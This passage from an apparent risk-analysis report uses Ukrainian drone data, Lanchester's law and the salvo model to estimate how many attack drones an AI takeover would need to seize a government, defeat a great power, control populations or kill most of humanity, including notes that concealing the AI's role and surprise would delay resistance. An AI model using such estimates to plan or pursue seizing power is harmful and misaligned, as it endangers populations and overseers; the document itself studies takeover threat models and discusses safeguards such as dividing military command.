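No published rate exists for the share of a stock within range of a target, so the chain below assumes half. It also allows for a shortage of targets. Jajcay writes that the vast majority of the team's flights were against targets that another weapon had already hit. A second strike can still finish off a damaged vehicle, so the chain counts half of the hits as effective.

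| Step | Share that remains | Drones left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in stock | | 1,000,000 | |
| Able to take off | 75% | 750,000 | Jajcay's team |
| Within range of a target | 50% | 375,000 | Assumption |
| Not jammed or shot down | 63% | 236,000 | Jajcay's team |
| Hit the target and explode | 68% | 161,000 | Jajcay's team |
| Find a target still worth hitting | 50% | 81,000 | Assumption |

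About 8% of the stock makes an effective strike. This estimate depends more on the two assumptions, the share of drones in range and the share of hits that are effective, than on the measured rates. The million drones would make about 6,000 effective strikes if those shares were 10% and 20%, and about 230,000 if they were 90% and 80%.

The measured rates could also be wrong for another army or another year. They come from one team on one part of the front, and Jajcay uses them to argue that NATO armies should not buy FPVs. Guidance has improved since then. If 70–80% of drones with AI-assisted navigation reach their targets, as Steckler estimates, the final figure would rise to about 140,000, ignoring duds. Long storage would lower the figure, to 54,000 if only half of the drones could take off.

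In a takeover attempt, fewer drones might be lost to jamming than at the front, but fewer might be in range.

### How many casualties drones cause in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between January and late October 2026. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports that the monthly toll was highest in March, at almost 34,000. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the same total, but ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency, so this is not independent confirmation.

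The count has some safeguards. The journalist Kabachynskyi explains that officials must verify a strike before it counts, and that the December 2025 total counts the wounded only if they are considered unable to return to the fight. Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone branch, says the real toll is higher because the branch counts only losses verified in Delta, the military's battlefield information system (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). But the officials who verify the strikes work for Ukraine, which wants to keep up morale and persuade allies to pay for drones.

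Estimates of the share of losses that drones cause also differ in what they cover. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPVs alone but doesn't explain how it reached the figure. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80% of casualties to small drones of all kinds. Jajcay, who is sceptical of FPVs, considers 60–70% for all drones "probably broadly accurate".

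There is less evidence about Ukrainian losses. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, quotes the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov as saying that FPVs caused 70% of injuries on the Ukrainian side, according to one medical facility near Pokrovsk. This figure includes civilians and concerns attacks along roads, so it may not hold for the whole front. Drones probably cause most casualties on both sides, but a high share does not mean that each drone is very effective, because it could also result from firing huge numbers of drones while artillery shells are scarce.

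The number of drones used per casualty is a better measure of effectiveness. The ministry's total works out to about 1,000 casualties a day. Ukraine was using 10,000–14,000 FPVs a day in June, according to Syrskyi, so it used about 10 to 14 per casualty. The ratio is rough because many FPVs attack vehicles and buildings, and other drones also cause casualties.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) gives the own totals of Brovdi's branch for the 12 months to June 2026. In 1.7 million sorties, its drones hit 360,000 targets and killed or wounded 102,000 soldiers, or about one hit for every five sorties and one casualty for every 17. The sorties probably include many reconnaissance flights, so the success rate of attack drones should be higher.

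The branch's monthly count of soldiers struck has since risen quickly, from 10,581 in April to more than 20,000 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Without sortie counts for the same months, it is impossible to tell whether the drones have become more effective or the branch is flying more of them.

### Cost per casualty

Most claims that inflicting a casualty with drones costs about $1,000 go back to Brovdi, Ukraine's drone commander. *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (Mazurenko, 2026) takes its figure from his interview with The Economist. Three months later he gave Reuters an average of $918 for the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports a similar estimate from the drone branch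 itself. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua quotes a much higher figure from Maksym Golubok, chief of staff of Ukraine's Charter Brigade.

| Who gave the figure | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brovdi, March 2026 | $878 | Equipment per soldier killed |
| Brovdi's branch, 2026 | $882 | Each confirmed strike on personnel |
| Brovdi, June 2026 | $918 | Each soldier "eliminated", averaged over a year |
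| Golubok | Up to $5,000 | Each infantryman killed |

The first three figures are probably versions of one calculation, and they may not be costs per death, because the branch's total of 102,000 includes wounded soldiers. If half of the 102,000 died, $918 per casualty would be about $1,840 per death.

The figures also seem to leave out many of the branch's flights. At $918 each, 102,000 casualties cost about $94 million, or $55 for each of the 1.7 million sorties. That is far less than the $300–400 price of an FPV or Jajcay's estimate of about $500 per sortie. Either reusable drones flew most of the sorties, or the branch counts only the equipment it used to attack soldiers.

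As a rough check, the national totals give 10 to 14 FPVs per casualty, or $4,000–5,600 at $400 per drone. This result is close to Golubok's figure and should be an overestimate, because it counts the cost of every drone toward casualties even though many destroyed equipment instead. Drones alone therefore probably cost between $900 and $5,000 per casualty. Pay, training and reconnaissance would add to that.

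Brovdi has an interest in a low figure because it supports the case for funding the branch more. Golubok has less reason to understate the cost and wants to reduce it to $100.

Founders Pledge compares a cost of around $1,000 with an earlier estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre thought AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400, and Founders Pledge writes that Ukraine's drones are "almost there". That overstates how close they are, because $1,000 is two and a half times Aguirre's figure and probably covers wounded soldiers as well as dead ones. Both organisations have an interest in the comparison, since the institute campaigns against autonomous weapons and Founders Pledge raises money for work on the risks they pose.

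The cost could still fall to Aguirre's level. TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* extends the trend from an estimated $1,650 in 2024 to $270–400 by 2030. It calls this an aggressive scenario, because the other side will respond with jamming, netting and more dispersed troops. The trend is based on estimates for only two dates, which may not have counted the same costs.

### Lanchester's square law

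Casualty rates from Ukraine describe attacks on soldiers. When two forces of machines fight each other, each side's losses also reduce the damage it can do to the other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled this during the First World War.

Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides. Let *a* be the number of B's units that each of A's units destroys per hour, and *b* the reverse. These rates measure quality. The losses per hour are then:

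dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes the right-hand sides equal:

aA × dA/dt = −abAB = bB × dB/dt

The left-hand term is half the rate at which aA² changes, and the right-hand term is half the rate at which bB² changes. The two quantities therefore fall together, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

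If the constant is positive, A still has units left when B has none. Each side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its number. Doubling a side's quality doubles its strength, but doubling its number quadruples it, because twice as many units fire twice as much and also spread the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

### 300 aircraft against 950

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, January 2026), applies this law to AI-controlled aircraft. It examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the first comparison, in which 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as good as each of its opponents, fight 950 cheaper ones.

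Strength of the 300: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Strength of the 950: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The larger force wins and has √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, aircraft left.

The cheaper force wins by only a thin margin, though ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time". If it had 900 aircraft instead of 950, the two sides would be exactly equal. It would lose if 6% of its aircraft could not take off, and in Jajcay's team a quarter of the drones could not.

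The ninefold advantage comes from the Second World War, when the German Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND analysts suggest that a ninefold advantage is about the most any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

The larger force could also be cheaper. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If those prices applied to the two sides, the 950 aircraft would cost about two-thirds as much as the 300. With equal budgets, the side with the cheaper aircraft could buy 4.7 times as many and overcome a quality advantage of up to about 22 to 1 (4.7²). However, the 300 jets are also uncrewed, so they might cost much less than a J-20.

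In Lanchester's equations, a jet with a ninefold quality advantage shoots down nine opponents for each loss only when the two sides are equal in number, a condition that ScienceBlog's description omits. Outnumbered 950 to 300, the better jets would at first destroy 2.8 aircraft for each one they lost. If they instead destroyed nine for each loss whatever the odds, they would eliminate all 950 and lose about 106.

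### When the square law fails

Loss records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War do not fit the square law, and massing aircraft did not bring the advantage the law predicts. One possible reason is that air battles often break up into small fights, so most of the larger force is not shooting at any given moment.

Suppose only 300 of the 950 cheaper aircraft could fight at once. They would attack in three waves of 300 and one of 50. Their combined strength would be 3 × 300² + 50² = 272,500, less than a third of what it was before. The 300 better jets would win with about 244 left.

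Drone armies face limits of this kind. In Jajcay's sector, as many as a dozen teams sometimes competed for a handful of radio frequencies, and a team could wait half an hour for a free one. A shortage of pilots also limits how many drones an army can fly at once. If an army has 10,000 crews that each fly one drone at a time, a larger stock lets it fight for longer but doesn't make it stronger at any given moment.

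Surprise also breaks Lanchester's law, because in his equations both sides fire from the start. A side that cannot respond gets no protection from its numbers. In Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation in June 2025, 117 FPVs damaged or destroyed more than 40 Russian aircraft at five airbases, according to Just Security. The drones cost about $117,000 and the aircraft over $7 billion. Spiderweb is a poor guide to an average drone's value, since few attacks achieve such surprise and Russia could take precautions afterwards. It is more relevant to a takeover attempt, which might begin before anyone knew the drones had a hostile controller.

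The law also assumes that surviving units keep fighting, but a one-way drone can attack only once. If the 950 aircraft were one-way drones, any that attacked would be lost. At the 43% hit rate of Jajcay's team, they would score about 409 hits, enough to destroy 300 aircraft if each fell to one hit and no two drones struck the same aircraft. At 10%, they would score 95 hits.

It is more natural to treat one-way drones as ammunition and their crews as the fighting units. Brovdi claims, also in Mazurenko's article, that the drone branch kills 400 Russians for every Ukrainian lost. That ratio compares human losses and excludes the drones the branch uses up.

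### The salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, developed a different model for ships that fire missiles at each other. Missiles arrive in groups, or salvos, and the defender can shoot some of them down. In its simplest form, the model is:

targets put out of action = (weapons on course − weapons the defence stops) ÷ hits needed per target

The answer can range from zero to the number of targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that drones are salvo weapons too.

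Suppose the defence can stop 400 drones in one attack and it takes two hits to disable a target. An attack by 500 drones disables 50 targets. An attack by 1,000 disables 300, so twice as many drones do six times the damage. If the defence could stop 800, the attack by 500 would disable no targets.

Extra drones only use up the defence's ammunition until the attack exceeds the number it can stop, after which every extra drone that is on course gets through. Small differences in either side's numbers can therefore decide the outcome, and so can attacking first. Hughes found that a weaker fleet could destroy a stronger one if its first salvo went unanswered. He had set out to show that navies should concentrate their power in fewer, more capable ships, but concluded that they should spread it across a larger number of less capable ones.

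Davis, a US Army colonel, thinks both models apply to land warfare. The salvo model applies at a distance, where drones can find and hit any large group of troops, so it is better to spread out. Lanchester's law applies once an army has suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors and has to mass its forces to take a position. The salvo model is the better starting point for one-way drones, but using it requires knowing how many drones a defence can stop at once, which outsiders rarely do.

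### Interceptors, jamming and guns

The best recent figures on defence cover Russia's long-range drones. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counts 6,421 launched at Ukraine in night-time attacks in November 2026. Ukraine brought down 5,284 of them, or 82%. The tally must be missing some launches, because it also lists at least 159 missiles launched but at least 194 downed.

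Speed makes a large difference to how many drones get through. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds, or 77%, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). It stopped 91% of the slower drones, which include decoys. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got past the defences. Jets therefore made up almost 60% of the launches and nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

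Some Ukrainian claims are higher. UNN's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* reports that Ukraine intercepts 95–99% of ordinary attack drones. Mykhailo Drapatyi, now Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in early December that it was intercepting 80% of jet-powered drones and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Ukraine's military has a reason to report success, but Drapatyi was also acknowledging a problem.

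Not every drone that gets past the defences hits its target. CSIS found that Shaheds hit less than 10% of the time. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that RUSI, a British research institute, had a similar finding for Ukrainian drones. RUSI's 10% figure applies to well-defended sites, and Russia has too many possible targets to defend them all.

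Russia's defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, according to Owl Insight, but it does not publish how many got through, so a success rate can't be calculated from its figures. The claimed total is nearly three times Ukraine's apparent monthly production of long-range drones. Ukraine may have expanded production, Russia may be counting smaller drones and decoys, or the total may be inflated.

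Interceptor drones have made defence against Shaheds much cheaper. Just Security reports that they accounted for 70% of the Shaheds intercepted around Kyiv in February 2026. In March, one two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement. Its Sting interceptors cost about $2,500 each, while a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million. A Shahed costs at least $35,000, so the defender can miss several times and still spend less than the attacker. But a Sting costs about six times as much as a $400 FPV, so the attacker has the cost advantage when using FPVs.

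Without cheap interceptors, a defender can run out of money or missiles. Ukraine used about 700 advanced Patriot missiles in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 that Lockheed Martin made in a year. In the Red Sea, according to Davis, a US naval interceptor cost over $15 million, while a Houthi drone cost at most $20,000.

Jamming costs little per drone, but Davis notes that both sides in Ukraine often adapt to a new method in less than 12 weeks. Molloy finds that FPVs now use a much wider range of radio frequencies than in 2023, and that neither side has enough jammers to cover them all along the front. StrategyPage's *Winning* estimates that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones use a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. Rob Lee's earlier estimates had Russia ahead, so the shares may have changed or the counts may cover different units.

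Ukraine also uses mobile gun crews and automated anti-aircraft guns, but the published totals do not show how many drones these weapons shoot down. Lasers might eventually be cheaper per shot, but Davis writes that they have seemed a couple of years away for more than a decade and still need too much power for small vehicles.

The 2026 war with Iran shows that a strong air force can limit its own side's losses but cannot prevent every drone and missile launch. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that the United States made over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, while Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and killed seven US service members. These losses are small for more than 6,600 weapons, but they exclude damage to other countries and to several US radars.

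None of these rates comes from an attack as large as the projected stocks would allow. The largest night-time attack on Ukraine in November involved 707 drones. If 10,000 drones attacked in one night, 1,800 would get through a defence that always stopped 82%, but 9,400 would get through one that could stop only 600 a night.

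## How large a stock each takeover route would need

An AI takeover could aim to seize one government, defeat one great power's armed forces, hold a population under control, or kill most of humanity, and each aim needs a separate estimate. The estimates are so rough that their errors are better stated in powers of ten than in percentages. An error of one power of ten means the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

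Each requirement is a number of one-way attack drones that the AI can direct. Each aim would also need things other than drones, such as people or machines to run what the AI had seized.

### Seizing one government

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a plotter would not need to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few would total roughly 1,000 to 3,000. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

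The paper is mainly about humans who use AI to take power, but it also considers people who attempt a coup with AI systems that are secretly misaligned. Such a coup might succeed, and the systems might then seize power for themselves.

A small force can be enough because a coup depends more on persuasion than on fighting. In *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (1968) describes a coup as a form of politics that needs guns "as an aid to persuasion". In the preface to the 2016 edition, Luttwak adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much, and fail completely if a civil war follows. Luttwak's example of a failure is Morocco in 1972, where air force jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner in flight and again after it landed. They killed eight people but not the king, and hundreds were soon arrested at the rebels' air base.

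Japanese rebels also failed in February 1936 with a force of about the right size. More than a thousand soldiers killed political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and within days the rebels' soldiers were deserting.

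Singh's *Seizing Power* best explains why similar forces succeed in one place and fail in another. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side that most other officers will join. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little effect on which side they chose. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the coup was collapsing. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

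A rough estimate of the drones needed can start with the guards around a government, since they would resist first. Neither Luttwak nor Singh gives a number that converts directly into drones, but Luttwak describes inner-core palace forces of at least several hundred people, and sometimes thousands. Ukraine uses about 10 to 14 FPV drones per casualty. At that rate, disabling 500 guards would take 5,000 to 7,000 drones, and disabling 5,000 would take 50,000 to 70,000. Most units give up long before they lose everyone, so the smaller figures are more realistic.

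A reasonable central estimate is 10,000 drones, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate applies only if other forces stay out, and it covers only the force needed at the start, because drones cannot run ministries or persuade civil servants to come to work.

### Whether other forces would stay out

Officers might hesitate if they did not know who was behind an attack. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarises Singh's point that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup can succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Waiting is often safest, and an attack by machines could be even harder to interpret than one by soldiers.

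*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The responses they preferred depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were mutually incompatible. A government that cannot agree on who attacked it may therefore lose days. But officials might agree faster if drones were attacking their own capital than they would after a cyberattack.

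Officers would lose most of their reasons for staying out once they knew that an AI was responsible. According to Singh, both sides in an ordinary coup avoid heavy fighting because they belong to the same nation and want to rule the country without destroying it. Soldiers would have less reason to hold back against machines. Human plotters can also offer their colleagues promotions and positions. An AI could make the same offers, but officers would have to trust it to keep its word once it no longer needed them.

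Coordination theory supports the same conclusion. If nearly every officer expects the others to oppose an AI, each has good reason to oppose it too. Singh finds that coups led by senior generals are the most likely to succeed, because generals have connections and influence over their colleagues. An AI would have no rank of its own. Orbach, who thinks Singh underrates ideology, argues that the Japanese rebels lost because no officer could defy an emperor they all considered divine. Loyalty to human government might similarly unite officers against an AI.

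An AI could also find it hard to hide its role for long. Turkish plotters seized a major television station in 2016 and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. An AI might control information better than the Turkish officers did, though it would have to mislead people with many independent sources.

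Other forces would therefore probably stay out only while they believed that humans were leading the coup or could not tell who was leading it, which might last hours or days. If they joined the fight, the AI would also need enough drones to defeat them, raising the number needed from about 10,000 towards the millions estimated for the second aim.

Governments already guard against human plotters by keeping separate security forces, so that none has a monopoly of force. Luttwak considers this by far the most important precaution, and it could also work against an AI takeover. South Korea merged three military security organisations in 1977, and two years later the general in charge of the combined command used it to take power. Forethought similarly recommends that no individual should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If 10,000 drones are enough to seize power,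 each command would have to be limited to a few thousand.

### Defeating one great power's armed forces

The United States has roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops, China about 2 million, and Russia between 1.1 and 1.5 million. The number of drones needed to defeat one of these forces depends on how many losses it would accept before it stopped fighting. The shares in this table are assumptions, and the number of drones per casualty comes from the Ukrainian figures.

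| | Size of force | Killed or wounded | Drones per casualty | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 million | 10% | 10 | 1.3 million |
| Central | 1.3 million | 30% | 12 | 4.7 million |
| High | 2 million | 100% | 14 | 28 million |

Russia's experience suggests that 10% is too low unless the losses are sudden. The Russian casualties that Ukraine attributes to its drones in 2026 equal at least 20% of Russia's active force. Russia kept fighting because it could recruit replacements. An army that lost as many people in a week would not have time to replace them, and its command might break down at a much lower level of losses.

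The earlier estimate that about 8% of the drones in a stock make an effective strike gives a similar central figure. At that rate, 4.7 million drones would make about 376,000 effective strikes, compared with 390,000 casualties in the central row. The agreement is partly luck, since many strikes hit vehicles instead of people.

Surprise could greatly reduce the number of drones needed. Ukraine's Spiderweb operation used only about three drones for each aircraft it damaged or destroyed. A prepared defender with plenty of interceptors could increase that number. The central estimate is therefore 5 million drones, with a range from 500,000 to 50 million.

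Even 5 million drones would defeat only the forces they could reach. Nearly all the projected drones are short-range, and could not attack submarines at sea or most bases deep inside a country. A great power that lost most of its army could still have nuclear missiles, so the estimate is closer to the number needed to defeat a land army than the number needed to make a country defenceless.

The defender would also have more time if the drones needed human crews. At the 66,000 launches a day calculated earlier for Russia's planned drone forces, 5 million drones would take 76 days to launch. An AI that could fly them without crews might use them much faster, but it would still have to get short-range drones within range of enough targets.

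If the AI took the drones from the country it was attacking, the defenders would lose every drone it gained. It might then need fewer than 5 million, especially if the country's army relied heavily on drones. But the army would still have its aircraft, artillery and infantry, and would know the locations of the depots that supplied the drones.

### Holding a population under control

Military planners often use a ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, 340 million Americans would require 6.8 million personnel, and a world population of 8.2 billion would require 164 million.

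The ratio goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), an article on how many troops it takes to restore order in another country. Quinlivan argues that the number depends more on the size of the population than on the number of guerrillas, because most of the troops have to protect people, control their movements and cut off support for the guerrillas, and only a minority go out to fight. The article counts soldiers, paramilitary forces and police together.

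| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 | Same ratio for the United States | Same ratio for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police in the early 1990s | 2.3 | 0.8 million | 19 million |
| Punjab, India, in the early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million | 47 million |
| Malaya in 1952 and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 6.8 million | 164 million |

Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and does not say that every operation needs 20 per 1,000. The number later became a rule. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes the research as concluding that success required 20 per 1,000. It adds that Quinlivan later applied this ratio to Iraq, which implied 500,000 foreign troops. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, says that the standard rests on "some questionable assumptions".

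The main problem is that the right ratio of personnel to population depends on how strongly people resist. After Germany surrendered in 1945, the US Army created a police-type force with one constable for every 450 German civilians, or 2.2 per 1,000. Quinlivan considers that force entirely adequate for its limited task of keeping public order. In Northern Ireland, Britain kept about 20 per 1,000 for more than 25 years. An AI ruling people who had accepted defeat might need a tenth as many personnel as one facing determined resistance.

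Harsh methods do not necessarily reduce the number of troops needed to control a population. Human rights groups accused Indian forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, but the campaign still needed 115,000 personnel for 20.2 million people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that in operations abroad, coercing a population takes more troops per resident than winning it over. Few people would willingly accept rule by a hostile AI, so the lower troop ratios may not apply.

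A different method compares the size of the security force with the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War, and found that governments nearly always won when they had more than ten troops per insurgent. By that standard, 6.8 million personnel could handle 680,000 insurgents, or 0.2% of the American population. If 1% took up arms, the same force would have only two troops per insurgent, and reaching ten would take 34 million personnel.

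A ten-to-one ratio predicts victory well in the institute's data, but it is a poor rule for planning a takeover because nobody knows in advance how many people will resist. Quinlivan quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the war in Malaya and called such ratios a "dangerous illusion". The population ratio at least starts from a known number. But by the ten-to-one ratio, 6.8 million could be too few by a factor of five if even a small minority fought.

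Keeping order in the capital alone would take 120,000 personnel, assuming 20 per 1,000 residents and a metropolitan area of 6 million people, about the size of greater Washington. That is twelve times the 10,000 drones estimated for seizing a government. Quinlivan warns that an outside force quickly loses credibility if it cannot bring visible order to the capital, so an AI could seize the government and still lose power within weeks.

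### Whether a ratio for soldiers fits machines

Soldiers sleep, take leave and rotate home, so a force of 20 per 1,000 residents has far fewer people on duty at any moment. Forethought calculates that an AI system could work about five times as many hours as a human. If a security robot could do the same, 4 robots per 1,000 residents would provide as many hours of work as 20 soldiers per 1,000, and the requirement would fall to 1.4 million robots for the United States and 33 million for the world.

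Machines could also watch more people. One camera drone can follow a crowd that would take many officers on foot, and software can search images from thousands of cameras at once. If an occupation required only surveillance, a ratio well below 4 per 1,000 might be enough.

But Quinlivan's troops mostly do work that an attack drone cannot. They search houses, guard prisoners, check documents and protect people who cooperate from reprisals. A drone can find a person who has broken a curfew, but someone else has to make the arrest. A one-way drone can only threaten or attack. An AI that relied on such drones would have to kill people for offences that a police officer could handle with a warning, which might increase resistance.

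The drones would also need constant replacement. If an occupation used up or wore out 10% of a 6.8-million-drone force each month, it would need 8.2 million new drones a year, more than Ukraine's planned output of military drones in 2026. The AI would have to keep factories running, probably with human workers, while controlling the population those workers came from. Having enough drones on the first day is therefore weak evidence that control would last.

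Ground robots with arms and hands would be better suited to policing. A force of 6.8 million would be several thousand times as large as Ukraine's probable fleet of armed ground robots, which are built for trench warfare. Factories making a million robots a month, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, would take about seven months to make 6.8 million and nearly 14 years to make 164 million.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader count of machines, which includes drones, autonomous vehicles and many kinds of mobile robots, and its comparison is less reassuring. It finds that the world's robots far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. However, this compares the whole world's machines with one government's workforce, and few of those machines could guard a prisoner.

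An AI that could use human police would need fewer machines. The United States would have about 780,000 trained officers at the ratio Quinlivan reports. Human rulers usually depend on police too. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, about 20,000 UN troops and police supervised roughly 60,000 local police, but Quinlivan judges that the UN force could not plausibly have coerced or protected the population by itself.

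The central estimate for the United States remains 6.8 million because no experience with machines justifies a different ratio. The requirement could be as low as 700,000 if many human police kept working and resistance was weak, or as high as 70 million if people resisted strongly and each drone was much less useful than a soldier. The same tenfold uncertainty in either direction gives a range of 16 million to 1.6 billion for the world.

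### Killing most of humanity

Published work on how AI could kill most or all people includes feasibility studies and invented scenarios, but neither kind estimates how many drones it would take.

The RAND study tried to judge whether AI could feasibly cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, says the three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, but not drones. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens or climate change, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident.

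RAND studied human extinction, a much higher threshold than the deaths of most people. If 99.99% of humanity died, more than 800,000 people would remain, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that RAND still considered AI capable of considerable devastation if someone gave it that purpose and enough access to critical systems. RAND's finding that extinction would be hard to cause therefore does not show that killing half of humanity would be equally hard.

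According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating as society collapsed. Only the second has much to do with weapons. A larger stock of drones would be of little use to an AI that could not keep its power supply or factories running without people.

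Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would have no need to hurry once humans had permanently lost control, so isolated survivors would be a lasting problem only for an AI with limited time. This is a strong objection to treating their isolation as a safeguard, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. The AI could then cause extinction after the takeover, and the number of drones that existed beforehand would hardly matter.

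Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios, including the one with fleets of tens of millions of drones, as possibilities to avoid. In that scenario, leaders programme stricter automatic responses to look tough, then can't relax them without looking weak. The drones keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die. The scenario helps explain how a war could escalate when nobody wants it to, but the size of the fleets is only part of the explanation.

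Fifty million drones could hardly kill 8.2 billion people on their own, because each would have to kill about 164. Large aircraft that flew many missions might do this, but FPVs could not. Most of the deaths would have to come from other weapons or from the loss of food, power and medicine. In another of their scenarios, machines take over farmland and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them. The number of weapons has almost no effect on the outcome in that scenario.

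*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on global catastrophic risk, also looks beyond the number of autonomous weapons and calls for more attention to cases where AI intersects with military technologies as destructive as nuclear weapons. A drone war that led to a nuclear exchange might begin with a small fleet, and the exchange could kill far more people than the drones did.

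The number of one-way drones needed for direct attacks can still be estimated, though only crudely. Killing half of humanity, or 4.1 billion people, would take at least 4.1 billion drones if each killed one person, and about 49 billion at the 12 drones per casualty used above. The second figure could be too high because civilians have less protection than soldiers, or too low because Ukraine's casualty figures include the wounded. The central estimate is 10 billion (10¹⁰) drones, with an error of one power of ten either way. In the central projection, about 6.5 million drones are delivered worldwide in 2039. At that rate, delivering 10 billion would take roughly 1,500 years.

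### Requirements beside projected stocks

The table compares the requirements with the projected stocks of one-way attack drones. It treats each national stock as though one actor could direct all of it, which makes the dates too early. For control of the United States, it uses only the American stock, since drones elsewhere would first have to cross an ocean.

| Aim | Drones needed | Range | When the central case meets the need | When the high case meets the need |
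|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize one government | 10,000 | 1,000–100,000 | 2020s: already met | 2020s: already met |
| Defeat one great power's armed forces | 5 million | 500,000–50 million | 2030s: Russia's stock, by 2039 | 2030s: Russia's stock by 2030, China's and the US stock by 2035 |
| Control the US population | 6.8 million | 700,000–70 million | Not by 2039 | 2030s: US stock, by 2035 |
| Control the world's population | 164 million | 16 million–1.6 billion | Not by 2039 | Not by 2039 |
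| Kill most of humanity | 10 billion | 1–100 billion | Not by 2039 | Not by 2039 |

In the low case, stocks are large enough only for the first aim, seizing a government. The United States, China and Russia each probably already have more than 10,000 attack drones. If seizing a government took 100,000, the current American stock of about 35,000 would be too small, but it passes 100,000 during 2027 in the central projection. For this aim, further growth in the stock matters less than whether other forces would intervene.

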